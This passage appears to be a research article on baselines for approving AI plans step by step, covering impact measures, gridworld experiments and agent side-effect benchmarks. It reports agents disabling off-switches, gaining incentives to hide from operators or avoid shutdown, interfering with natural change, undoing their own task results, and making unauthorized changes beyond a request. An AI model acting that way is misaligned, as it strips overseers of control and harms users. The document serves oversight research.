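# Per-step and cumulative baselines for approving AI actions in a world that earlier actions have changed

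## Approving AI plans one at a time in a changing world

An AI system usually works on a long task through a series of plans. An evaluator (a person, another AI system, or a mixture) approves or rejects each plan. Each approved plan changes the world a little, and the next plan starts from the changed world. To tell whether a plan changes too much, the evaluator needs to compare its result with a state of the world, actual or hypothetical, which researchers call the *baseline*.

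There are two broad kinds of baseline. A per-step baseline moves forward with every round, so the evaluator sees only what the newest plan adds. A cumulative baseline stays fixed at the moment the AI system began to act, so the evaluator sees everything the system has done since. The two are nearly equivalent for a single plan but can differ greatly by the hundredth.

Most of the theory comes from work on side effects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by rewarding it. Researchers wanted an agent that could, for example, carry a box across a room without breaking a vase on the way. Someone who approves plans has much the same worry, but the setting is different enough that applying the results takes some care.

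### The round of approval

Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives a general description of such a process, which he calls the *open agency model*. People prompt generative models with a goal, and the models produce many different plans. Other models critique the plans and help select among them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitoring guides revisions. Drexler contrasts this division of work with the older picture of advanced AI as a single agent, in which one opaque system contains the goals, plans and actions, and people may get only one chance to set the goals.

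Building a factory is one of Drexler's examples of a task that suits the model. Suppose the planning models propose a way to clear the site, the critics find nothing wrong with it, and machines clear the site. The planning models then have to propose foundations for a site without trees. If the clearing also blocked a stream, they have to plan for the blocked stream too, and whoever evaluates the foundations will find the blockage already part of the landscape.

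Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that one very capable model could fill several of them. His follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, lists the roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans, and leaves the choice to humans. The safety argument rests on fault tolerance. The models usually do approximately what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, so the architecture keeps the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action low and leaves room for revision. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of articles, keeps the same general picture, with people steering very capable AI through structured workflows.

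Drexler does not say, in either the open agency essay or *Role Architectures*, which state of the world the evaluator should compare a plan's result with. His "comparison and evaluation mechanisms" seem to compare rival plans with each other, and the better of two plans can still change a great deal. Budgets come closest to limiting change, but they cap only what a task may consume, and a plan can block a stream while staying well within its budget.

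This is a minor complaint about two short essays on architecture, since nothing in their model prevents anyone from adding a baseline. But someone has to add it, and the default favors a per-step baseline. *Role Architectures* recommends language models for episodic tasks, which are independent trials with no memory carried between them. An evaluator of that kind sees the current world and the current plan. It can't use a cumulative baseline unless someone also gives it a record of how things stood at the start.

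### Terms and notation

Researchers state the options exactly using a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. The *state* $s_t$ is the condition of the world at step $t$, and the AI system begins in $s_0$. An *action* $a_{t-1}$ moves the world from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, possibly with randomness. In an approval process, one action stands for one approved plan. The set of actions includes a *noop*, which has the same effect as switching the system off for that step.

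The evaluator compares the state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$. A *deviation measure* $d(s_t; s'_t)$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the *threshold* $\tau$ is the largest number the evaluator will accept. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explicitly separates the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure, so that one can see which of the two causes a given problem.

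One more piece of notation covers the hypothetical states. Write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state at step $t$ if the AI system had acted as it did for the first $k$ steps and then done nothing. The four baselines are then:

- The *initial-state baseline*, $s'_t = s_0$, is the world as it was when the AI system began to act.
- The *inaction baseline*, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now had the AI system done nothing since the start.
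- The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now had the AI system done everything it did except its latest action.
- The *previous-state baseline*, $s'_t = s_{t-1}$, is the world as it stood just before the latest action, with no allowance for change that would have happened anyway.

The initial-state and inaction baselines are cumulative, while the stepwise inaction and previous-state baselines are per-step. Names vary. For example, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, use a "future inaction" baseline, the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, which serves the same role as the stepwise inaction baseline.

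In the discussion under her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explained that a baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not that is what should happen. It is meant to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. The previous-state baseline does not do this, which may be why it gets less attention than the others. Alexander Turner wrote in the same discussion that he liked the previous-state baseline a lot but that it seemed to give an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. All four baselines create some incentive of this sort.

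Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* and interpreted each choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. With the initial-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was in good order at the start; with the inaction baseline, that existing processes would bring about good order if left alone; and with the stepwise baseline, that people and processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. An approver should probably take the last assumption seriously, since it relies on somebody noticing the blocked stream and responding before the next plan comes up.

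The baselines also differ in what an evaluator must know to use them. The initial and previous states are on record, but the two inaction baselines are hypothetical and have to be worked out. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for studying side effects, gets the inaction baseline by copying the initial state and running it forward $t$ steps with no agent in it. Because the simulated world is chaotic, repeated runs end in different states, so the baseline has to be the whole distribution of end states. Outside a simulation, the world can't be copied and run this way. Naiff and Goel accordingly count a prediction model as a third ingredient, next to the baseline and the measure. With an inaction baseline, an evaluator who decides before the plan runs needs that model twice, to predict the world with the plan and the world without it.

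"Doing nothing" can be defined in more than one way. Krakovna and colleagues take it to mean a sequence of noops. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead use the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagine the start signal passing through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The two definitions can give different baselines. For example, if a company's AI system sits idle, the work doesn't get done, but if the company had never had the system, it might have hired people to do the work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also points out, about both inaction baselines, that doing nothing is not always safe.

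### Turning a difference into a number

Any two states of the world differ in countless ways. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge, because whatever an AI does or fails to do leaves particles in different places, and the differences compound over time. Measuring an AI's impact by raw physical change gives absurd answers. Naiff and Goel retell the case of an AI that works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, enough to shift the orbits of the planets noticeably within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

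One solution is to list the features that matter and check only those. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of variables, as unrelated as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that any large scheme would disturb at least some of them. An ordinary approver would have a much shorter list, such as a water level, some account balances and who has access to which files, so a plan could change more of the world without affecting anything on it.

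The two best-known deviation measures do without a list of features and look at what remains possible. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, starts with how easily an agent can get from one state $x$ to another state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under that policy, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes distant states count for less. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

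$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The score is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and nothing happens by chance, the score is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but now can't. In a world of 1,000 states, a plan that makes 50 of them unreachable scores 0.05.

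*Unreachability* is a simpler measure than relative reachability because it considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, instead of averaging over every state. But it jumps to its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a small grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside and can still move it later. Agents with the unreachability measure took the short route under all three baselines in the test (initial-state, inaction and stepwise inaction). Agents with relative reachability performed almost perfectly under all three, so the fault lay in the unreachability measure.

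*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still pursue other goals?" Take a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, each of which stands for some goal the agent might have had, and let $V_r(s)$ be the most reward an agent could expect from state $s$ onwards if its goal were $r$. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use:

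$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses, even though a more capable agent might seem harmless or even welcome. Turner and colleagues count gains because of the problem of shutdown. An agent that hides from its operators can pursue almost any goal better than one that lets them switch it off, and a measure that counted only losses would give the hiding a score of zero.

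The goals in $\mathcal{R}$ need not be the right ones. *Conservative Agency* drew them at random in its grid-world experiments, and five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. The paper's explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals are related. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

For now, the two measures probably serve an approver better as a precise statement of what "too much change" could mean than as something to run on every plan. The experiments took place in worlds of a few dozen squares, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is intractable in anything more complex. The measures also have a gap in principle, because both track only what the agent itself can still do. Naiff and Goel discuss an agent that builds a second agent. The first agent's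 own abilities stay the same, which satisfies a measure that discourages gains, but the measure doesn't count the helper's abilities.

### Penalty and gate

Nearly all of this research had one use in view, a penalty inside the agent's own reward. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote it as $U = u - \mu R$, with $u$ the agent's task, $R$ its impact and $\mu$ a weight. Krakovna and colleagues apply the same idea at every step:

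$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

The agent gets its task reward $r$ minus the deviation, with a weight $\beta$ that sets how much deviation matters.

An approval gate instead passes the plan if $d(s_t; s'_t) \le \tau$ and blocks it otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues considered hard limits of this kind and thought them too inflexible for a general rule about side effects. In their example, an agent that must never make the starting state unreachable can't break an egg to make an omelette, however much someone wants one. A penalty allows the agent to break the egg when the reward is large, and still protects the vase when going around it takes only a few seconds.

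A gate is inflexible, but that is also the reason to want one. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore called for an upper bound on the task reward, so that no reward could justify a huge impact. A gate blocks a plan that exceeds its limit on impact, however large the reward. In an open agency, critics can consider a plan's benefits separately when they choose among proposals, so the gate only has to enforce the limit.

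A penalty lowers the agent's total reward for every deviation, however small, so small deviations add up. A gate lets through any plan below its threshold, so a plan that deviates by two thirds of the limit passes as easily as one that doesn't deviate at all. Unless someone keeps a running total, that deviation doesn't count toward the next decision. This allows *cumulative drift*, a large total change made up of steps that each passed.

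Most known failures of impact penalties involve an agent that maximises its reward and finds some perverse way to shrink the penalty. A planning model that never learns from the gate's verdicts has no such incentive to shape its plans around them, but a model that trains on past approvals, or that sees its rejections and tries again, may well acquire one. So the definitions used for penalties also apply to gates, but the findings about incentives apply only to the extent that the planning model is, in effect, optimising against the gate.

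*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the attainable-utility penalty while the agent is at work instead of during training. One agent proposes actions, separate overseers score them, and the system compares those scores with the scores of a cautious default action, chosen afresh in each state. This is close to Drexler's division of roles, with a per-step comparison added. But the overseers' concern is still a penalty, so an action with enough utility can outweigh it.

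### A reservoir

To illustrate the choice of baseline, suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water. It loses 1 unit per cycle naturally and is never refilled. In each cycle, an AI system proposes a plan that draws 2 more units for some useful purpose. The gate blocks any plan that draws more than 3 units. Serious harm begins when the level falls to 70 units.

The state is the water level, so $s_0 = 100$, and a noop lets the level fall by 1. The deviation is the number of units by which the level is below the baseline, and $\tau = 3$. After the first plan, the level is $s_1 = 97$. After only one cycle, the initial-state and previous-state baselines are both 100 and the two inaction baselines are both 99, so the deviation is 3 or 2 and the plan passes either way. Relative reachability, without discounting, would measure the deviation from the inaction baselines as a fraction of all levels.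 The level can still be 99 or 98 if it starts from 99, but not if it starts from 97, so the loss is 2 of the 101 whole-number levels from 0 to 100, or about 0.02.

From the second cycle on, the four baselines are all different states. Harm depends on how much water is left, but the gate measures only the difference between two levels, and its rule does not include the number 70. To let useful plans through and still keep the AI system from drawing the reservoir down to 70, should the gate compare each plan with the current state, the starting state, or the state that would exist if the AI system had done nothing?

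## Choosing what each plan is compared with

After five approved plans, the reservoir holds 85 units. Natural loss took 5 of the missing 15 units, and the AI system's plans took the other 10. How far the world has moved depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Level in the baseline | Deviation after the fifth plan | Gate with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 87 | 2 | passes |
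| Previous state | 88 | 3 | passes |
| Inaction | 95 | 10 | blocks |
| Initial state | 100 | 15 | blocks |

The per-step deviations were 2 and 3 after the first plan and will stay the same as long as there is water to draw. The cumulative deviations grow every cycle, by 2 units when measured from the inaction baseline and by 3 when measured from the initial state.

A gate with a cumulative baseline and a threshold of 3 would have stopped the AI system much earlier, because the second plan already brings the deviation to 4 or 6. An evaluator who changes the baseline therefore has to change the threshold too, since a limit of 3 units that is reasonable for one plan is far too tight for a whole task.

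Serious harm begins when the reservoir falls to 70 units, and only with the initial-state baseline does that level correspond to the same deviation in every cycle. A deviation of 30 from the initial state always means that 70 units are left. With the inaction baseline, the corresponding deviation shrinks as the reservoir loses water on its own. By cycle 20 it would have lost 20 units without any action, so a deviation of only 10 means that 70 units are left. If the reservoir never lost water by itself, the initial-state baseline would be the obvious choice.

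### Changes the AI system did not cause

An evaluator who uses the initial-state baseline counts every change since the start, whatever caused it. Turner and colleagues give the moving hands of a clock as an example. If the agent can't affect the clock, penalizing the clock's movement does no harm, because the penalty is the same whatever the agent does. But an agent that can stop the clock gets a smaller penalty by stopping it. Researchers call this *interference*, which means preventing changes that other people or nature would have made, in order to keep the world near the baseline.

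Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to bring out this behavior. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or pushes it off the belt on the way. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. An agent penalized for that loss therefore scores better if it pushes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it.

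An approval gate can have the same effect, even if the planning model learns nothing from the gate's decisions. Suppose the AI system leaves the reservoir alone for three cycles and the level falls to 97. In the fourth cycle, any plan that lets the natural loss continue ends at 96. The gate blocks every such plan, even one that has nothing to do with water, because 96 is 4 units below the initial state. A plan to dam the outflow ends at 97 and passes, although the gate should have blocked it if a village downstream drinks from the outflow.

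None of this happens when the AI system is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues accept the initial-state baseline for such cases.

### The world without the AI system

With the inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the empty dish doesn't count. In the reservoir, the 5 units of natural loss also occur in both worlds, so only the 10 that the AI system drew count. Most people probably have this comparison in mind when they ask what an AI system has done to the world.

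*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still uses this comparison, taking the value of the world with no AI agent deployed as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. People keep improving that world. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, the world starts close to what people want and tends to move closer. Its expected value without an agent is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 would remain if the world stayed frozen in its initial state and about 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on to make.

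If an agent displaced those people and delivered a value of 6, it would look like a clear success compared with the frozen initial state, even though people would have done better without it. So an evaluator who uses the initial state can be too lenient or too strict, depending on whether the world was getting better or worse by itself.

The problem with the inaction baseline is that it can encourage *offsetting*, which means undoing the effects of earlier actions to return towards the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a grid world called Vase. A vase is moving along a belt and will fall from the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every remaining step. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the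 vase breaks and the penalties stop, but the agent keeps the reward it has already collected.

In an approval process, the rescue would use up part of the deviation limit for as long as the vase stayed whole. A plan to put the vase back on the belt would free up that part, so the plan would easily pass the gate.

Offsetting can also be what people want. In one of Vika's examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. A good agent closes the door behind it so that strangers can't walk in. This undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier action, as putting the vase back does. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, distinguishes the two cases by the purpose of the effect. The agent should undo the open door because it was only a means to the shopping, but it should leave the vase unbroken because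 that was the goal of the task.

Vika's solution is to keep the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and design the task reward to discourage undoing the result. In the vase world, the agent would get a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. It would then lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would avoid in penalties.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for staying in. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a new reason to resist being switched off.

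The last objection applies mainly to agents that maximize a reward. A gate has no task reward, so the evaluator needs another way to identify the task's intended effects. The simplest way is probably for whoever sets the task to list them, so that the evaluator can leave them out of the deviation. Such a list is much shorter than a list of everything the AI system shouldn't disturb, and people usually know what they asked for. But someone has to write "the vase stays whole" as well as "take the vase off the belt".

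### The world one step earlier

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both interference and undesirable offsetting. The sushi moves along the belt whether or not the agent takes its latest action, so the agent gains nothing by pushing it off. Taking the vase off the belt counts as a change once, in the same step that brings the reward. In the next step's baseline, the vase is already safe on the floor, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change.

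The stepwise inaction baseline is also easier to compute. The evaluator needs the previous state and a prediction of one idle step, plus a longer prediction for delayed effects. With the inaction baseline, the evaluator also has to know how many steps have passed since the start. Vika wrote in 2020 that researchers considered stepwise inaction the best choice available, though her post is mostly about its flaws. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still adopts it, on the grounds that it counts each effect only once and does not penalize an agent for doing nothing.

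The same property causes the stepwise baseline's main problem, because each change counts once and then becomes part of the baseline, whether or not anyone wants to keep it. Once Vika's agent has opened the front door, an open door is the default, and the agent has no reason to close it. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the good kind of offsetting along with the bad. This is also why the reading in the reservoir example is 2. The evaluator correctly measured the effect of the fifth plan, but that measurement doesn't include the effects of the other four.

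The previous-state baseline differs from this one by one step of natural change, so the two are identical in a world where nothing changes by itself. In the reservoir, that step is the 1 unit between 3 and 2. This difference is enough to bring interference back. When the person eats the sushi, the dish disappears, and an agent that stood by is penalized for the change. It would have been penalized less for holding the dish still. An approver might reasonably ignore this if natural change is slow compared with the AI system's plans.

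Turner's objection about shutdown is more serious. He argued that the agent is currently running and able to stay that way, so allowing a shutdown is an enormous change from its current state. An agent that is off can't pursue any of the goals that attainable utility uses to measure its abilities. Turner was replying to a commenter under Vika's post who doubted the objection, since letting people switch the agent off seems like the option with the least impact.

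When people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so a stepwise inaction baseline includes the shutdown if the prediction runs far enough ahead. Accepting shutdown then counts as no change, and hiding from the operators counts as a large one.

Turner's objection also depends on the deviation measure. A gate that measures only the water level gives the same reading whether the AI system is on or off. But if a previous-state gate measures the system's own options, a plan that ends with "hand control back to the staff" could fail because the handover reduces those options.

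### The gridworld experiments

The experiments behind most of these claims date from 2018 and 2019. Krakovna and colleagues compared the initial-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines in three grid worlds: Sushi, Vase and Box, a box-pushing world. They did not test the previous-state baseline.

Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which builds a table by trial and error of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes. Its actions were entirely random at first and became steadily less so over the first 9,000 episodes. In the last 1,000, it always took the action it rated best. It received 50 points for reaching the goal in Sushi and Box, and 50 for taking the vase off the belt in Vase. It lost 1 point for each move in Box. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of doing nothing.

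The researchers also kept a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured whether it had done the task safely. They rescaled this score so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one, and averaged it over 20 runs. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights produced safe behavior, which makes the failures more convincing. The successes are somewhat less convincing, because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to use in choosing the weight.

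The deviation measure had eight versions. Unreachability was either discounted or undiscounted. Relative reachability was also either discounted or undiscounted, and each of those versions counted either losses only or all changes. Attainable utility also counted either losses only or all changes, but it was always discounted because the undiscounted version had trouble converging. Combining the eight versions with three baselines gives 24 penalties. The table lists the worlds in which each penalty led to unsafe behavior.

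| Deviation measure | Initial state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Sushi | none | none |
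| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sushi | Vase (some runs) | none |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | none |

The results fit the arguments well. With the initial-state baseline, every version of relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions led it to put the vase back. With stepwise inaction, those same measures caused neither behavior.

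Unreachability passed Sushi with the initial-state baseline only by accident. The agent can't return to the starting state in that world whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. Unreachability failed in Box because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so even the safe push counts as irreversible.

Among the better measures, the only one that succeeds with the inaction baseline is undiscounted relative reachability with losses only. It counts a change only if the change makes some state permanently impossible to reach. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. An approver who cares only about irreversible losses could therefore use the inaction baseline with much less worry about offsetting. But this measure doesn't penalize reversible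 changes, however large. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that penalizing reversible changes requires the stepwise baseline.

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. So the agent behaved fairly well in Sushi and well in Vase without a penalty, and adding one with the wrong baseline made it behave badly. It needed a penalty only in Box.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with attainable utility in five grid worlds, some of them borrowed. In Options, the agent can push a crate irretrievably into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it can disable an off-switch before a shutdown. Offset uses the vase on the belt, and in Interference the agent can block a pallet moving toward a person. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a side effect subtracted 2 from a hidden score. The agents in the baseline comparison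 planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

With stepwise inaction, the agent achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. With the inaction baseline, it failed only Offset, where it returned the vase to the belt. With the initial-state baseline, it failed Interference, by stopping the pallet, and Correction, by disabling the off-switch. A Q-learning agent with no penalty failed Options, Damage and Correction but passed Offset and Interference, which again suggests that the baselines created the problems in those two worlds.

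The two papers report different results for the off-switch. In the same kind of test, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the initial-state baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it at their default penalty weight of 0.67 and left it alone only at weights above 1. The difference may come from the weights, since Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight, but the two penalties also use different scales. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agent disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. They had no results for stepwise inaction, because their method of predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing assumed a world without chance events.

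These experiments are old and very small. Most of the worlds were designed to bring out one particular fault, so the results show that interference and offsetting can happen but tell us little about how often they would happen in practice. The larger gap for someone who approves plans is that each world contains a single vase, dish, crate or switch and each episode ends within a few moves, so an agent has no chance to do harm through many small changes. The stepwise baseline's perfect record therefore comes from tests that leave out its main weakness.

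### Tests with language-model agents

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison of baselines using agents built on language models. Several benchmarks from 2026 check such agents for side effects, but each uses one baseline without testing it against the others.

Most of them use something close to the initial-state baseline. *Agent-Diff* (2026) runs each task in an isolated sandbox, compares the state before and after, and requires the task's specification to account for every difference. It has to exempt some fields, such as the time an entry was last updated. This is a small version of the clock-hands problem, because a few things change by themselves even in a sandbox, and somebody has to list them. *ClawsBench* (2026) compares the databases behind simulated office services in the same way.

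*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares data, access rights and settings before and after. Its main outcome measure is data that the agent lost or altered beyond what the task required and that a recovery drill fails to restore. This measure resembles the version of relative reachability that counts only permanent losses.

A full comparison of states finds damage that a check of the task's goal misses. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused 20 cases of damage on one task involving a record of a planned change. In 18 of them, the agent left the record's status field alone and edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan. The test environment's checker scored all 18 as successes because it checked only what the goal mentioned.

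But a sandbox is a poor place to compare baselines. If only the agent acts, the initial state is the same as the state the world would be in without the agent, except for an occasional timestamp. The agent has no natural changes to interfere with, and no vase that it could save from breaking and then put back in danger.

Overman and Bayati come closest to testing the choice of baseline. They tried four default actions as baselines, and the rate of harmful outcomes stayed within 1.1 percentage points of their target each time, but all four were per-step baselines.

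*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses lists of permitted changes instead of a baseline. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks has its own list, and any other change by the agent counts as a violation. Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs contained at least one unauthorized change. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although they completed similar shares of the tasks. Some violations exceeded the scope of the request, such as canceling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one.

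Such a rule never counts changes made by other people, so the agent gains nothing by interfering, and it would need separate permission to put the vase back. For routine office work, this may well be better than any of the four baselines. However, somebody has to write the list for every task, and permitting each of a hundred changes does not mean permitting their combined effect.

### When doing nothing is a bad default

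Both inaction baselines assume that an idle AI system is a sensible point of comparison. In the discussion under her post, Vika defended this assumption in terms of responsibility, arguing that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. That seems right for a newly deployed AI system but less so once people rely on it, because its inaction can then do harm that nobody would have suffered if it had never existed.

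Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The problem is worst for stepwise inaction, which assumes at every step that the system stops steering. But the ordinary inaction baseline is also unsafe if the system took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, the default outcome at any moment is a crash, which would also spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

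The gate at the reservoir could fail in the same way. Suppose the AI system also operates a valve, and the reservoir would lose an extra 50 units whenever the system did nothing for a cycle. The level is 88 units at the start of the fifth cycle, so the stepwise baseline is 37 after the extra loss and the usual loss of 1. A plan that keeps the valve shut and draws 40 units leaves 47, which is 10 above the baseline. A gate that counts shortfalls therefore passes the plan, even though it draws twenty times the usual amount and takes the reservoir far below the level at which serious harm begins.

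The natural remedy is to replace "do nothing" with a safe default, such as "follow the road" or "keep the valve shut and draw no water". Turner suggested training a simpler policy to supply the default at each step, so that the comparison would reflect what normally happens. Lindner and colleagues think experts could write safe defaults for particular tasks, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the general problem unsolved for any system that needs continuous control. An approver is somewhat better placed than a researcher who wants a general method, because many organizations already have a written procedure for running a service when its usual operator is away.

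Lindner and colleagues' other objection builds on Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about compounding differences. In a chaotic environment, every action, even an ordinary one such as moving around, incurs a heavy penalty, so the agent's best choice is to do nothing. Lowering the penalty's weight lets the agent act again, but the penalty then no longer separates serious side effects from chaotic noise. A gate has the same problem, because a low threshold blocks every plan and one high enough to let ordinary plans through would also let serious damage through.

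The problem gets worse as the evaluator's predictions improve. An evaluator with a rough model of the weather can't tell that today's plan will change next month's rain, but one with an excellent model can, and would have to count the change. Describing the world more coarsely, for example by looking at total demand instead of at each customer, helps up to a point. But some chaotic effects are large enough to show up in coarse descriptions too, and Lindner and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems may change how they represent the world, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail. They conclude that evaluators have to rely more on the deviation measure, which should count a hurricane but not a slightly different week of weather.

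This problem affects both inaction baselines, but it affects the ordinary one more, because the actual world and the inaction world have been diverging since the start. The evidence for checking predictions also runs out as plans accumulate. After one plan, an evaluator can check a prediction about an idle reservoir against many earlier idle days. After several hundred plans, a company that uses the AI system has different staff, customers and suppliers than it would otherwise have had. There is no record of the company it would have been, only a model's predictions, so nobody can tell whether the calculated deviation from it is right.

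### Matching the baseline to the conditions

No single baseline suits the reservoir. Stepwise inaction measures the newest plan most fairly, but the measurement stays at 2 while the water runs out. The initial-state baseline tracks the water down to 70 units, but the gate may then block harmless plans and approve the dam. It is probably better to use a per-step baseline for each plan and a cumulative one for the total, with a separate threshold for each. Which per-step baseline and which cumulative baseline to use then depends mostly on how much the world changes by itself and how well anyone can predict those changes.

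| Conditions | Baseline that fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is the only source of change, as in a sandbox | Initial state | Timestamps and other small automatic changes |
| Harm begins at a fixed level of something measurable | Initial state, for that quantity only | Plans that hold back natural or human change |
| The world changes by itself in a predictable way, and total impact matters | Inaction | Plans that undo the purpose of the task; predictions that nobody can check after a long time |
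| People and other systems keep responding to what the AI system does, and the question is what one plan adds | Stepwise inaction | Small changes that add up; side effects that nobody has a reason to undo |
| Inaction would be dangerous, as with a moving car | Stepwise comparison with a safe default action | Who defines the default, and whether it is still safe |
| Natural change is slow, and nobody can predict an idle step | Previous state | Interference; a bias against shutdown if the measure covers the system's own options |
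| Small differences grow quickly into large ones | None of the four without a measure that ignores noise | A threshold that blocks everything or nothing |

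## Predicting the delayed effects of a single plan

With the stepwise inaction baseline, predicting one idle step is enough to measure what a plan has changed by the time it ends, but many plans do most of their damage afterward.

Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step after the drop, the vase is falling but intact, so the world differs from the baseline only in where the vase is. A few steps later, it hits the ground. By then the agent's latest action is a different one, such as walking to the elevator, and the baseline leaves out only that action. The vase was already falling before the agent walked away, so it also breaks in the baseline, and the comparison never counts the break as an effect of the agent's actions.

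The gate at the reservoir can fail in the same way. Suppose that in the first cycle the AI system proposes to install an automatic pump that will draw 2 units per cycle from the second cycle on. The level after the first cycle is 99 with or without the pump, so the deviation is 0 and the plan passes. The AI system then does nothing more, and the gate measures a deviation of 0 in every later cycle. But the level falls by 3 units per cycle, and after the eleventh cycle it is 69, below the point at which serious harm begins.

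### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which is a prediction of what follows if the AI system does nothing from a given state onwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare two of them:

1. Start from the state just before the plan and split the future into two branches. In one branch the AI system carries out the plan, and in the other it does nothing for that step.
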